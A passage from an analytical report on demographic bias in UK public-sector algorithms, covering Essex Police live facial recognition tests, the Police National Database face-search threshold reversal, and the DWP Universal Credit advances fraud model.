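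An earlier version of the assessment, which Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request, contained a more basic mistake. In it, the force promised to set the threshold at 0.6 or above because error rates were equitable at that level. That finding came from the laboratory's test of the NEC software, which Essex did not use. Each supplier has its own scoring scale, so a threshold that suits one product may be too loose or too strict for another. According to Jennings, the force has used a threshold of 55, equivalent to 0.55, in every deployment, which is below the minimum it had promised.

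Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham, told Computer Weekly that the assessment was "clearly inadequate" and a "cut-and-paste exercise". The force replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. This is a weak answer because *Bridges* made police forces themselves responsible for checking for bias.

### The July 2024 test and the live results

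The force ran its own test on 23 and 24 July 2024, using police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 0.45 and concluded the software was safe at that setting. Jennings does not give the number of officers or any results by group. In January 2025 the force told Big Brother Watch that it had not done any "formal or detailed" testing, which suggests the July exercise was mainly a check that the equipment worked.

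A small test was very likely to find no false alerts. The laboratory later estimated that, at a threshold of 45 and with a watchlist of 1,800, the software would falsely match about 1 in 8,300 passers-by. At that rate, even a test with 1,000 walks past the camera would have a nearly 90% chance of producing no false alerts. The force sensibly chose the stricter threshold of 55 for live use.

By the time of the latest assessment, the force had carried out 76 deployments and scanned 2,586,230 faces. It reported 350 positive alerts, 4 false ones and 120 arrests. Precision was about 99%, with about one false alert per 650,000 faces. The laboratory estimated a rate of 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800 at the same threshold, which would have meant about 45 false alerts.

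Part of the difference may come from how the force counts false alerts. Under the procedure in Essex Police (2026), an operator compares the two pictures after an alert and tells officers only if the match looks right. If the force leaves out alerts that the operator rejects, its total of four reflects the operator's checks as well as the software's accuracy. The laboratory's estimate is also very uncertain. Most of the false alerts in its test were for Black people, who almost certainly made up a larger share of its sample than of the crowds in Essex.

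The first known mistake happened in Southend on 19 October 2024, when officers approached the wrong person. The force blamed a low-resolution thumbnail photograph on the watchlist, and Corsight changed the software to reject such images. Three more false alerts followed within nine days in August 2025:

- On 18 August, the software matched someone to an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which it should have rejected.
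- On 23 August, the score was 55.19, barely above the threshold.
- On 26 August, the score was 75.46. The watchlist photograph was a large file, but it showed a missing child from the side.

The force later attributed all three to the quality of the uploaded images. That explanation is convincing for the first and partly convincing for the third, where the problem was the angle of the face. The second looks more like an ordinary algorithm error, since Jennings describes the image as of reasonable quality and the two people as similar in appearance. A threshold of 60 would have prevented the second but not the third. Jennings does not give the sex or ethnicity of any of the four people the software wrongly matched, which is the oddest omission for an equality assessment.

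The force's review of the Southend deployment also contained an early sign that the system was missing people on the watchlist. Staff replayed the footage at a lower threshold of 0.40 and got the original five alerts, one of which was false, and four new ones. The new alerts appeared to be correct, although staff could not be sure. If all four were correct, the live system had found only four of the eight people it could have found at the lower threshold. Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the field test four months later produced a similar figure.

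### The Cambridge field test

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 paid actors of varying age, sex and ethnicity past the cameras on police vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. The researchers knew who was on the watchlist and who had walked past, so they could count the people the system missed. The police cannot do this in an ordinary deployment.

Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the threshold of 55. The system identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups. Jennings puts the difference between Black and white participants at about 10 in every 100.

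False matches were rare, and Jennings summarises the finding on them as "Disparity doesn't exist in incorrect identification". *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, gives a fuller account. Six people were wrongly identified, four of them Black, although Black people made up one in four of the sample. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

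If each of the six had a one-in-four chance of being Black, the probability of exactly four being Black is 15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75², or 3.3%. Adding the chances of five and six gives 3.8%. This is below the usual 5% cut-off, but with so few errors one person makes a large difference. If three of the six had been Black, the probability of a result at least that uneven would have been 17%. The make-up of the watchlist also matters. The software is more likely to confuse people who look alike, so a list with many Black faces would give Black passers-by more chances of a false match. The result justifies a larger test but does not prove bias, and it does not support Jennings's statement that there was no disparity.

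### The laboratory's test on older footage

The second study's results were more favourable to the force. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on the 2022 video from the NEC test. The analysis covered 401 recruits, most of whom had walked past the cameras ten times. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of them when they were on the watchlist. The table shows results with a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs.

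| Group | True positive rate at 55 | True positive rate at 45 | False positive rate at 55 | False positive rate at 50 | False positive rate at 45 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asian women | 89% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0.75% |
| Asian men | 92% | 95% | 0.22% | 0.44% | 0.67% |
| Black women | 88% | 94% | 0.83% | 2.67% | 5.02% |
| Black men | 94% | 97% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 1.76% |
| White women | 89% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
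| White men | 86% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0.23% |

The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 55 and judged the algorithm equitable there. For false alerts, this conclusion rests on seven alerts involving three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The rates imply that the woman triggered five of the seven, on about half of her walks. The laboratory acknowledged that there were too few alerts to reveal a difference.

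Results at a threshold of 50 are more informative because there were more errors. Ten people had false alerts, and none of them was white, although white people made up 42% of the sample. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of this would have been about 0.4%. The laboratory did find the differences at 50 significant. They probably persist when the threshold rises by five points, even if the errors become too rare to measure. With a watchlist of 1,800, however, the estimated false positive rate for Black women at 50 is only about 1 in 3,700. The laboratory therefore considered the system equitable at 50 with a list of that size, but not with a list of 18,000, where the rate would exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests.

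The system correctly matched Black men most often and white men least often, much as in the Cambridge test. The laboratory compared all six groups together and got a p-value of 0.15. A rough comparison of only those two groups gives a p-value of about 0.002. Choosing the two most different groups after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but correcting for this by multiplying the p-value by 15, the number of possible pairs, still leaves it below 0.05. However, more of the Black recruits attended on the day when the system worked best for everyone, which explains some of the gap.

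### How the two results can both be right

The two tests differ most on how many people the system finds, with the laboratory reporting 89% and Cambridge about half. The laboratory used clear, custody-style photographs taken on the same day as the video. All five filming days were bright summer days, and staff had told the recruits not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. Even so, the laboratory's rate ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments. The Cambridge actors walked past the force's own cameras in February, in the conditions Essex officers faced. The software version may also have differed. The Cambridge result is therefore probably the better guide to how well the force's vans were performing in early 2025, while the laboratory's result shows what the algorithm can do with good images.

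A higher overall rate also makes a disparity harder to see, because the same bias in the software can produce a smaller gap. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve, and scores for Black people on the watchlist average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those for white people. If conditions are poor and the system finds 50% of the white people, it will find 60% of the Black people, a gap of 10 points. If conditions are good and it finds 89% of the white people, it will find 93% of the Black people, a gap of 4 points.

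The gap between Black and white participants was about 10 points in the Cambridge test and 3 points in the laboratory's. With the laboratory's sample, the margin of error on that comparison was about 4 points either way, so its test had about an even chance of detecting a gap of 4 points. Its statistically insignificant result therefore does not contradict the significant one from Cambridge.

The Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent panel that advises public services in Essex, discussed the studies on 2 December. It told Essex Police not to ignore either result and suggested bringing both research teams together to explain the difference. The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but its published account mentions no such meeting. The account describes advice from Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, about where to set the threshold based on the laboratory's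 figures.

### From the pause to the restart

The force's last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, six months after the field test. It had scanned nearly 900,000 more faces between May and then. Its documents give two reasons for stopping. Jennings writes that the force paused after the three false alerts, but also lists the pause among the force's responses to the Cambridge findings. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a later summary of the tests, mentions only the Cambridge report. Both reasons may be true. The force had both sets of results by 2 December and received the laboratory's report three months after the Cambridge one, so the Cambridge report must have arrived by early September.

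The public learned about the pause from a regulator, nearly seven months after it began. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had audited the force in November 2025 with its consent, and published the results as *Essex Police* (2026) on 17 March, a few days after the Cambridge and laboratory reports came out. In it, the ICO disclosed that the force had paused deployments because of possible accuracy and bias risks. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the ICO told the force to reduce those risks before starting again.

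The ICO nevertheless gave the force a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition. That rating concerns compliance with data protection law and does not establish that the force met its equality duty or that the software treated groups equally. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner, said that forces must fully understand the systems they use, and the ICO recommended that all forces routinely test for bias from the technology, its training data or the make-up of watchlists. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the ICO made 107 recommendations to the five forces it audited, and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

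Essex Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* fell short of the ICO's advice on watchlists. It lowered its rating for the risk of bias from medium to low, partly because staff would check that watchlists did not unfairly represent any gender or ethnicity. Officials reviewed the document on 13 March 2026 and kept the low rating. Yet the force says in its summary of the tests that it does not collect demographic data on watchlists except for occasional detailed studies, so it cannot routinely make the check that partly justifies the rating.

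Big Brother Watch (2026) said the force appeared to have taken the supplier's claims "at face value and deployed a system they had not even tested". The criticism about relying on the supplier is fair for the early assessments. The claim that the system was untested leaves out the July 2024 exercise, though that exercise could not have shown whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Big Brother Watch also said its earlier warnings had proved right. This is only partly true, because those warnings were mainly about false matches, while the clearest finding was about correct matches.

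Essex Police deserves some credit for commissioning two independent studies, publishing them and suspending a system it considered useful. It restarted deployments in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55, after revising its procedures. Every quarter, staff must now review alerts and their outcomes, broken down by age, sex and ethnicity. Under the revised procedure, the threshold should normally be at or above the level where tests detect no bias, but a senior officer may lower it for a deployment, recording the reasons.

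The force also asked Corsight to improve the algorithm, and Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reported that the force believed an update had corrected the bias. The restarted system may differ from the versions that both research teams tested. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reported a company announcement of results from the first 22 deployments: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and no false matches. That is one alert for every 2,000 faces, compared with one for every 7,400 before the pause. The update may have helped the system find more people, but the force had also widened its watchlist to include missing people at medium risk. The announcement gave no figures by ethnicity.

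### Whether finding more Black suspects is discrimination

Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, explained its main finding to Wilding and Booth by saying that an offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be identified "if you're Black". The obvious reply is that the police have a good reason to look for these people, and no one has a right to escape arrest because the software is worse at recognising others. Making it worse at recognising Black people too would remove the disparity, but it would help only the suspects who avoided arrest.

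This reply shows that a correct match can be lawful in an individual case, but not that the system is fair. If tax inspectors investigated dishonest returns only from one ethnic group, the policy would be discriminatory even if every investigation were justified. The Essex disparity is much smaller and apparently unintended, so the closer legal comparison is indirect discrimination. The force applies the same software and threshold to everyone, but wanted Black people face a greater chance of arrest than wanted white people. A claimant would have to persuade a court that this counts as a "particular disadvantage", even though the arrests are lawful. No British court appears to have ruled on this.

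Who is disadvantaged also depends on the purpose of the watchlist. Essex Police uses the cameras to find missing people who may be in danger, and these people benefit from a correct match. If the software recognises men more easily than women, a missing woman is less likely to be found. In the section on sex, Jennings says that nothing can be done when the software misses someone for reasons such as make-up or changes in appearance, but does not mention the Cambridge finding about women.

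The force's main defence is that its data show no disparity in what happens after an alert. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walk past, and the software finds 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people. If officers arrest half of those found in each group, they arrest 30 Black people and 25 white people. An analyst who looks only at the alerts will find a 50% arrest rate for both groups and miss the disparity in whom the software finds. In November, the force acknowledged to the Data Ethics Committee (2025) that it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed.

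Recording the ethnicity of people on watchlists would help, but not enough to reliably detect the disparity in this example. If 10% of the people on the list who walked past were Black, the disparity would raise their share of alerts to about 12%. Among 350 alerts, that means 41 Black people instead of 35, a difference well within chance. A quarterly review would cover even fewer alerts. The force also needs regular field tests, because only they count the people the system misses.

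If a court did find a particular disadvantage, the force's justification would depend largely on the alternatives. Adjusting the threshold is a poor one. By the laboratory's figures, lowering it from 55 to 45 would narrow the gap in correct matches between Black and white men from about 8 percentage points to 5, but would make false alerts about Black women six times as common. An improved algorithm could narrow the gap in correct matches without widening the disparity in false alerts, and Corsight says it has made progress. But the force would need to show that the update worked, and there appears to be no published test of it by sex or ethnicity.

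## What happened when bias was found: the Police National Database

Essex Police paused its cameras after tests found a disparity. The Police National Database is a much larger system, used by forces across the UK. Police leaders raised its match threshold to reduce bias, but reversed the change a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

The system is the face-search function of the Police National Database, through which forces share intelligence. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, because it works on existing pictures instead of a live crowd. An operator uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a phone. Software from Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and returns a list of the most similar faces. The operator compares the faces and passes any likely match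 to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test reports about 25,000 searches a month.

Without a threshold, every search returns candidates, even if police have never arrested the suspect. With one, some searches return nobody.

A false match directly affects someone other than the person in the uploaded picture. This person's old custody photograph happens to look similar, and they may never learn that police considered them a suspect. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes many people whom the police never charged.

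### The laboratory's results

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, using photographs of 401 volunteers from the earlier NEC study. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, again balanced by sex and ethnicity. In 3,513 searches, the collection included another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914, it did not, so any candidate the software returned was wrong.

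When the right person was in the collection and no threshold was set, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The bias appeared when the right person was not in the collection. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The table shows results for men and women separately.

| Group | True positive rate at 0.90 | False positive rate at 0.90 | At 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 | At 0.70 |
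|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

The false positive rate of 0.04% for white people means one mistake in 2,500 searches. The laboratory ran fewer searches than that for white volunteers, so any exact ratio between the groups is unreliable, but the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Comparing only Black and white men at 0.80 would have missed most of the problem, which fell on Black women. The false positive rate also varied with age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

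At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found some groups more reliably than others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the collection, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. At 0.85 it found about 97% of both Black and white volunteers, and made too few false matches for the laboratory to detect a significant difference between groups. On these photographs, 0.85 looks like a good compromise.

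Facial recognition software can perform more evenly than this. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, NEC's software showed no demographic variation in retrospective searches in the earlier test, which used largely the same photographs.

The live database probably produces different rates. It holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test did, which makes false matches more likely, and it is unlikely to be evenly balanced between groups. White men account for 69% of the arrests in the figures the laboratory cites, so a white male suspect probably has far more potential lookalikes in the live database than in the test. That would raise the false positive rate for white suspects and could make the ratio between groups smaller.

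The laboratory also estimated who would appear as a false candidate if the people in the uploaded pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates but appear in only about 1% of the uploaded pictures. This probably overstates their share in practice, because the estimate still used the evenly balanced collection of custody photographs. The laboratory pointed out that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance of candidates more than the algorithm's bias does. For example, a force that searched mostly for Black suspects would get mostly Black candidates even from unbiased software.

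### Fewer leads and fewer mistakes

Suppose police run 2,000 searches for Black suspects and 2,000 for white suspects, and half the suspects in each group have a photograph in the database. The table below applies the laboratory's rates to these searches. A correct lead is a search that finds the suspect, and a false lead is one that returns a candidate when the suspect is not in the database.

| Threshold | Correct leads, Black suspects | Correct leads, white suspects | False leads, Black suspects | False leads, white suspects | All leads |
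|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 998 | 997 | 510 | 116 | 2,621 |
| 0.80 | 992 | 987 | 55 | 0 | 2,034 |
| 0.85 | 968 | 969 | 6 | 0 | 1,943 |
| 0.90 | 869 | 913 | 0 | 0 | 1,782 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removes 678 leads, 620 of them false. The difference in false leads between Black and white suspects falls from 394 to 6. Raising it to 0.90 removes the last six false leads but also 155 correct ones, 99 of them for Black suspects.

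At first, though, raising the threshold increases the ratio between the groups' false positive rates. At 0.70, the rate is about 4 times as high for Black people as for white people. At 0.80, it is nearly 140 times as high, because false matches have almost disappeared for white people but not for Black people. An official who looked only at the ratio might conclude that raising the threshold had made the system less fair, even though the change produced 455 fewer false leads in searches for Black suspects.

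The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, but a picture used in a real search may come from a shop camera and be dark, blurred or taken from above. The right person would then often get a lower score, so a high threshold could lose many more correct leads than the table shows.

### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office had evidence of bias before the laboratory began its work. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had been able to search the database by face since 2014 and that earlier versions of the software had similar problems. The Home Office updated the algorithm in 2021. Its own tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. By then, *Bridges* had confirmed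 that the equality duty continues while a system is in use. The previous government commissioned the independent test in winter 2023, alongside work to significantly increase facial recognition searches.

Some of the later dates come from *Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament. The laboratory gave the Home Office its initial findings in March 2024. Police chiefs learned about the bias in September, according to National Police Chiefs' Council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw while reporting for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold and recorded that this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex.

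The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month. Home Office ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024.

The forces had a serious point, since a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. But the fall from 56% to 14% is in possible matches, not correct ones. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. A fall of three-quarters in live searches suggests that many of the old leads were false, that correct matches score much lower on real pictures, or both. False leads would be a reason to keep the higher threshold, while low scores for correct matches would be a reason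 to lower it. The police could have investigated this by rerunning searches from solved cases, where they already knew the suspect's identity, but Wilding and Boffey don't mention any such test.

The police could also have tried a setting between the two, or a higher threshold only for clear pictures. The Home Office could have updated the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that version 5.9 was current when the results came out, and that Cognitec, the supplier, said its upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced bias. The laboratory could have tested that claim on the photographs it already had.

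Instead, pressure to use the system grew. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. That month, Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the police inspectorate wanted forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. Inspectors recommended checking images against the database before closing an investigation. Police had already run more than 250,000 searches in 2024.

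### What outsiders learned, and when

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, 21 months after it received the initial findings. It said the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its search results "in a limited set of circumstances". The main circumstance is that the suspect is not in the database, as in every search for someone police have never photographed in custody. Nobody has published how common such searches are.

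The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office said that, at the setting the police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's test, the rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below. The police were therefore probably using a threshold in the range where the test found large differences between groups.

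The ICO learned of the problem only the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December. Deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that no one had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police. She also referred to "historical bias", although police were still using the software.

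Elected police and crime commissioners, who hold forces in England and Wales to account, were also critical. Their association, the APCC, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But forces may not have recognised or recorded such arrests, and nobody knows how many innocent people police questioned.

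### The equality assessments

The Home Office says the police chiefs' council has updated its "impact and equitability assessments" to meet the equality duty. This implies that earlier versions existed, but the Home Office gives no dates for any version. It also doesn't link any assessment to the new algorithm in 2021, the higher threshold in 2024 or the reversal a month later. The public therefore can't tell whether officials reconsidered equality when they restored the more biased setting, or revised the documents only after the final test report.

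The reversal could still have complied with section 149, because the council knew about the bias and weighed it against the effect on investigations. But if the council never found out how many of the lost leads were correct, it did not know what the public would gain from the lower threshold. A court might well find this too little information for a decision affecting tens of thousands of searches a month.

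An indirect discrimination claim would raise the harder issue of whether the lower threshold was proportionate, given the alternatives. To bring one, someone who appeared wrongly on a list of candidates would first have to find out. No court appears to have ruled on the database's facial recognition by November 2026. The lawsuit that Wilding and Boffey mention is Thompson's, which concerned live cameras.

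### The 2026 inspection

By the time the results came out, the government had asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine whether the bias had affected people. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026. They found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

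They also found problems with the human checks, which the Home Office and police had presented as the main protection against bias. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Operators uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

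Bot Mutiny does not report how many people the bias affected, and poor records would make that number difficult to produce. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, reported that the inspectors found police did not always log their use of the technology. It gave the inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026 as 291,341 searches, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The recorded share was 56% before the police raised the threshold in 2024. A lower threshold could explain the increase, but so could better pictures or a different way of counting.

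Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs' council, said he was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". The ICO also examined this kind of searching in an audit of Leicestershire Police, which it described in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The ICO does not appear to have fined anyone or taken formal enforcement action over the bias in the national database.

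### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's software with an algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the algorithm with images from the same police dataset. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the algorithm can search accurately at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups. This is a much better result than Cognitec's, although a test on a few hundred volunteers could miss a small difference.

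By November 2026 the Home Office was describing the result more strongly, calling the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The test supports that description only at particular settings and for the groups and kinds of pictures the laboratory used. The Home Office also said forces could start using the algorithm in 2027, although in December 2025 it had expected the system to become operational in 2026.

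Ministers plan a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, along with a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog would monitor compliance and enforce standards. These were still proposals in November 2026.

### Why the correction did not last

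The dates suggest that the police began correcting the bias before outsiders learned about it. Police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 without any public pressure, and the Home Office had bought and tested the replacement algorithm before it published the results. It is unclear how far the bias prompted the purchase, since the algorithm was for a new national matching service.

The correction failed because its drawbacks were much easier to see than its benefits. Forces noticed at once that they were getting fewer leads, and they could complain to the council that had set the threshold. The people whom the higher threshold protected did not know they had been at risk. The ICO and the police and crime commissioners might have argued for them but did not know about the bias.

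On the day it published the results, the Home Office announced the inspection and opened a consultation on a new law, but inspectors were still reporting bias in the algorithm eleven months later. If more people had known about the bias in September 2024, the reversal might have been harder to defend, though no one had the power to veto it.

The same thing could happen with the new algorithm. The Home Office says it will monitor the system in use, but it also says police can consider changing the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complain that they are getting too few leads, the police could choose a threshold at which the laboratory's favourable result no longer holds.

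## Measuring outcomes in use: a benefit fraud model

Police records were too poor to show how many people the national database's bias had affected. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British welfare benefits, has far better records for a model it uses to look for fraud, including which requests for money the model flags and what staff decide about each one. In July 2025 it published results by age and nationality, which showed large disparities. It promised to retrain the model and kept it running in the meantime.

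### How the model works

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive. In 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

Claimants once had to attend a face-to-face appointment before getting an advance. When the department began taking applications online, fraud became a serious problem. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that government auditors counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in the first 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million. The department introduced the model as one of several new controls.

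DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's algorithm register, describes a classifier that learned from the outcomes of past requests for advances. It uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. If the probability is high enough, the model refers the request to a caseworker and DWP holds back the payment. The caseworker examines the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. A refused claimant can ask again, and their main Universal Credit claim does not automatically fail.

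According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), age is the only protected characteristic among the model's inputs. The department includes it because age can affect the size of an advance. Staff decisions also go back into the model's data, which could create a feedback loop.

Caseworkers do not see the risk score or learn that the model referred the request. The department also sends them a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. This discourages them from assuming that every request is suspicious, and it lets the department estimate how much fraud the model misses.

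### How the disparities became public

The department had evidence of a problem with older claimants about two years before it published any figures. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reported that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, found the department was analysing the model's fairness every week because of "some evidence of bias towards older claimants". This meant that the model tended to select them. A minister told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, that officials had carried out an equalities assessment of the trials. The department would not publish the trial results because fraudsters might learn from them.

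Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, kept questioning the department. It used evidence from the Public Law Project to conclude that the department had not done enough to understand the model's impact. The department admitted to the committee that its pilot algorithm "did not work very well at first". In a letter, *TM26* (Schofield, 2023), the department's most senior official promised to report every year on any bias detected, starting with the 2023–24 accounts.

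In February 2024 the department's analysts found statistically significant disparities, in both referrals and outcomes, for every characteristic they examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. The accounts mentioned none of these disparities and stated only that the analysis had raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on customers".

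The Public Law Project obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that redactions hid which age groups the model selected more often and whether disabled people fared better or worse. The analysts had not examined race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. The department had no immediate concerns about those characteristics either, because the same safeguards applied to everyone, chiefly that a human made the decision. The Court of Appeal had rejected similar reasoning in *Bridges*.

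In January 2025 the committee said it was still concerned and asked the department to share its results. The department briefed the committee's members privately in June and published its next assessment on 17 July. The freedom of information request had revealed that disparities existed, but parliamentary pressure probably did more to get the numbers published.

### What the July 2025 assessment found

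The assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group and what share of those referrals ended in a refusal (their precision). The department applies the four-fifths rule, with the upper limit of 1.25, to both measures.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative precision |
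|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

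Every difference was statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The exact ratio of 49.24 is unreliable because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. They can get Universal Credit only through a partner or because they moved from tax credits, an older benefit, and the department warns that the group is small and unusual. Still, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It may have arisen because the model had few earlier requests from such people to learn from.

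The department considers a result good if the two measures are "consistent". If the model refers a group more often and its referrals for that group are also more often correct, the department takes this as a sign that referrals match the amount of fraud in the group. It was therefore satisfied with the results for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness, but not with those for people aged 45 and over or non-UK nationals.

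This test is badly designed because precision is the share of fraud among a group's flagged requests, not among all its requests. In the invented welfare department's figures, flags matched each group's rate of wrong claims exactly, yet the ratios of 2.0 for flags and 1.0 for precision would look inconsistent. The test can also be too lenient. It passed the results for couples because both ratios were below 1, although a referral was only about a quarter as likely to be right for a couple as for a single claimant.

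The results for nationality and age therefore suggest different problems. The model's referrals were about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so they may have reflected a real difference in the fraud that staff found. The burden on honest non-UK nationals is still a concern. For people aged 55 to 65, the model made many more referrals and they were much less reliable, which is stronger evidence that the model was faulty.

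Age is also an input, so the department might have to justify direct age discrimination. Its reason for using age looks weak. Universal Credit has a lower standard rate for people under 25, which could justify distinguishing a claimant of 20 from one of 40, but doesn't explain why the model should distinguish a claimant of 40 from one of 60.

### Counting wrongful referrals

A wrongful referral here is a referred request that a caseworker then approves. The department published ratios without the underlying rates, so to estimate wrongful referrals we assume that the model refers 1% of requests in each comparison group and that its precision there is 30%. The 1% rate is realistic. If the model referred much more than 2% of people aged 35 to 44, a ratio of 49.24 would mean that it referred more than 100% of those aged 66 and over.

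| Per 10,000 requests | Referred | Refused | Approved after review | Wrongful referrals relative to comparison group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparison group | 100 | 30 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Non-UK nationals | 227 | 66 | 161 | 2.3 |
| Aged 55–65 | 280 | 49 | 231 | 3.3 |
| Aged 16–24 | 167 | 61 | 106 | 1.5 |
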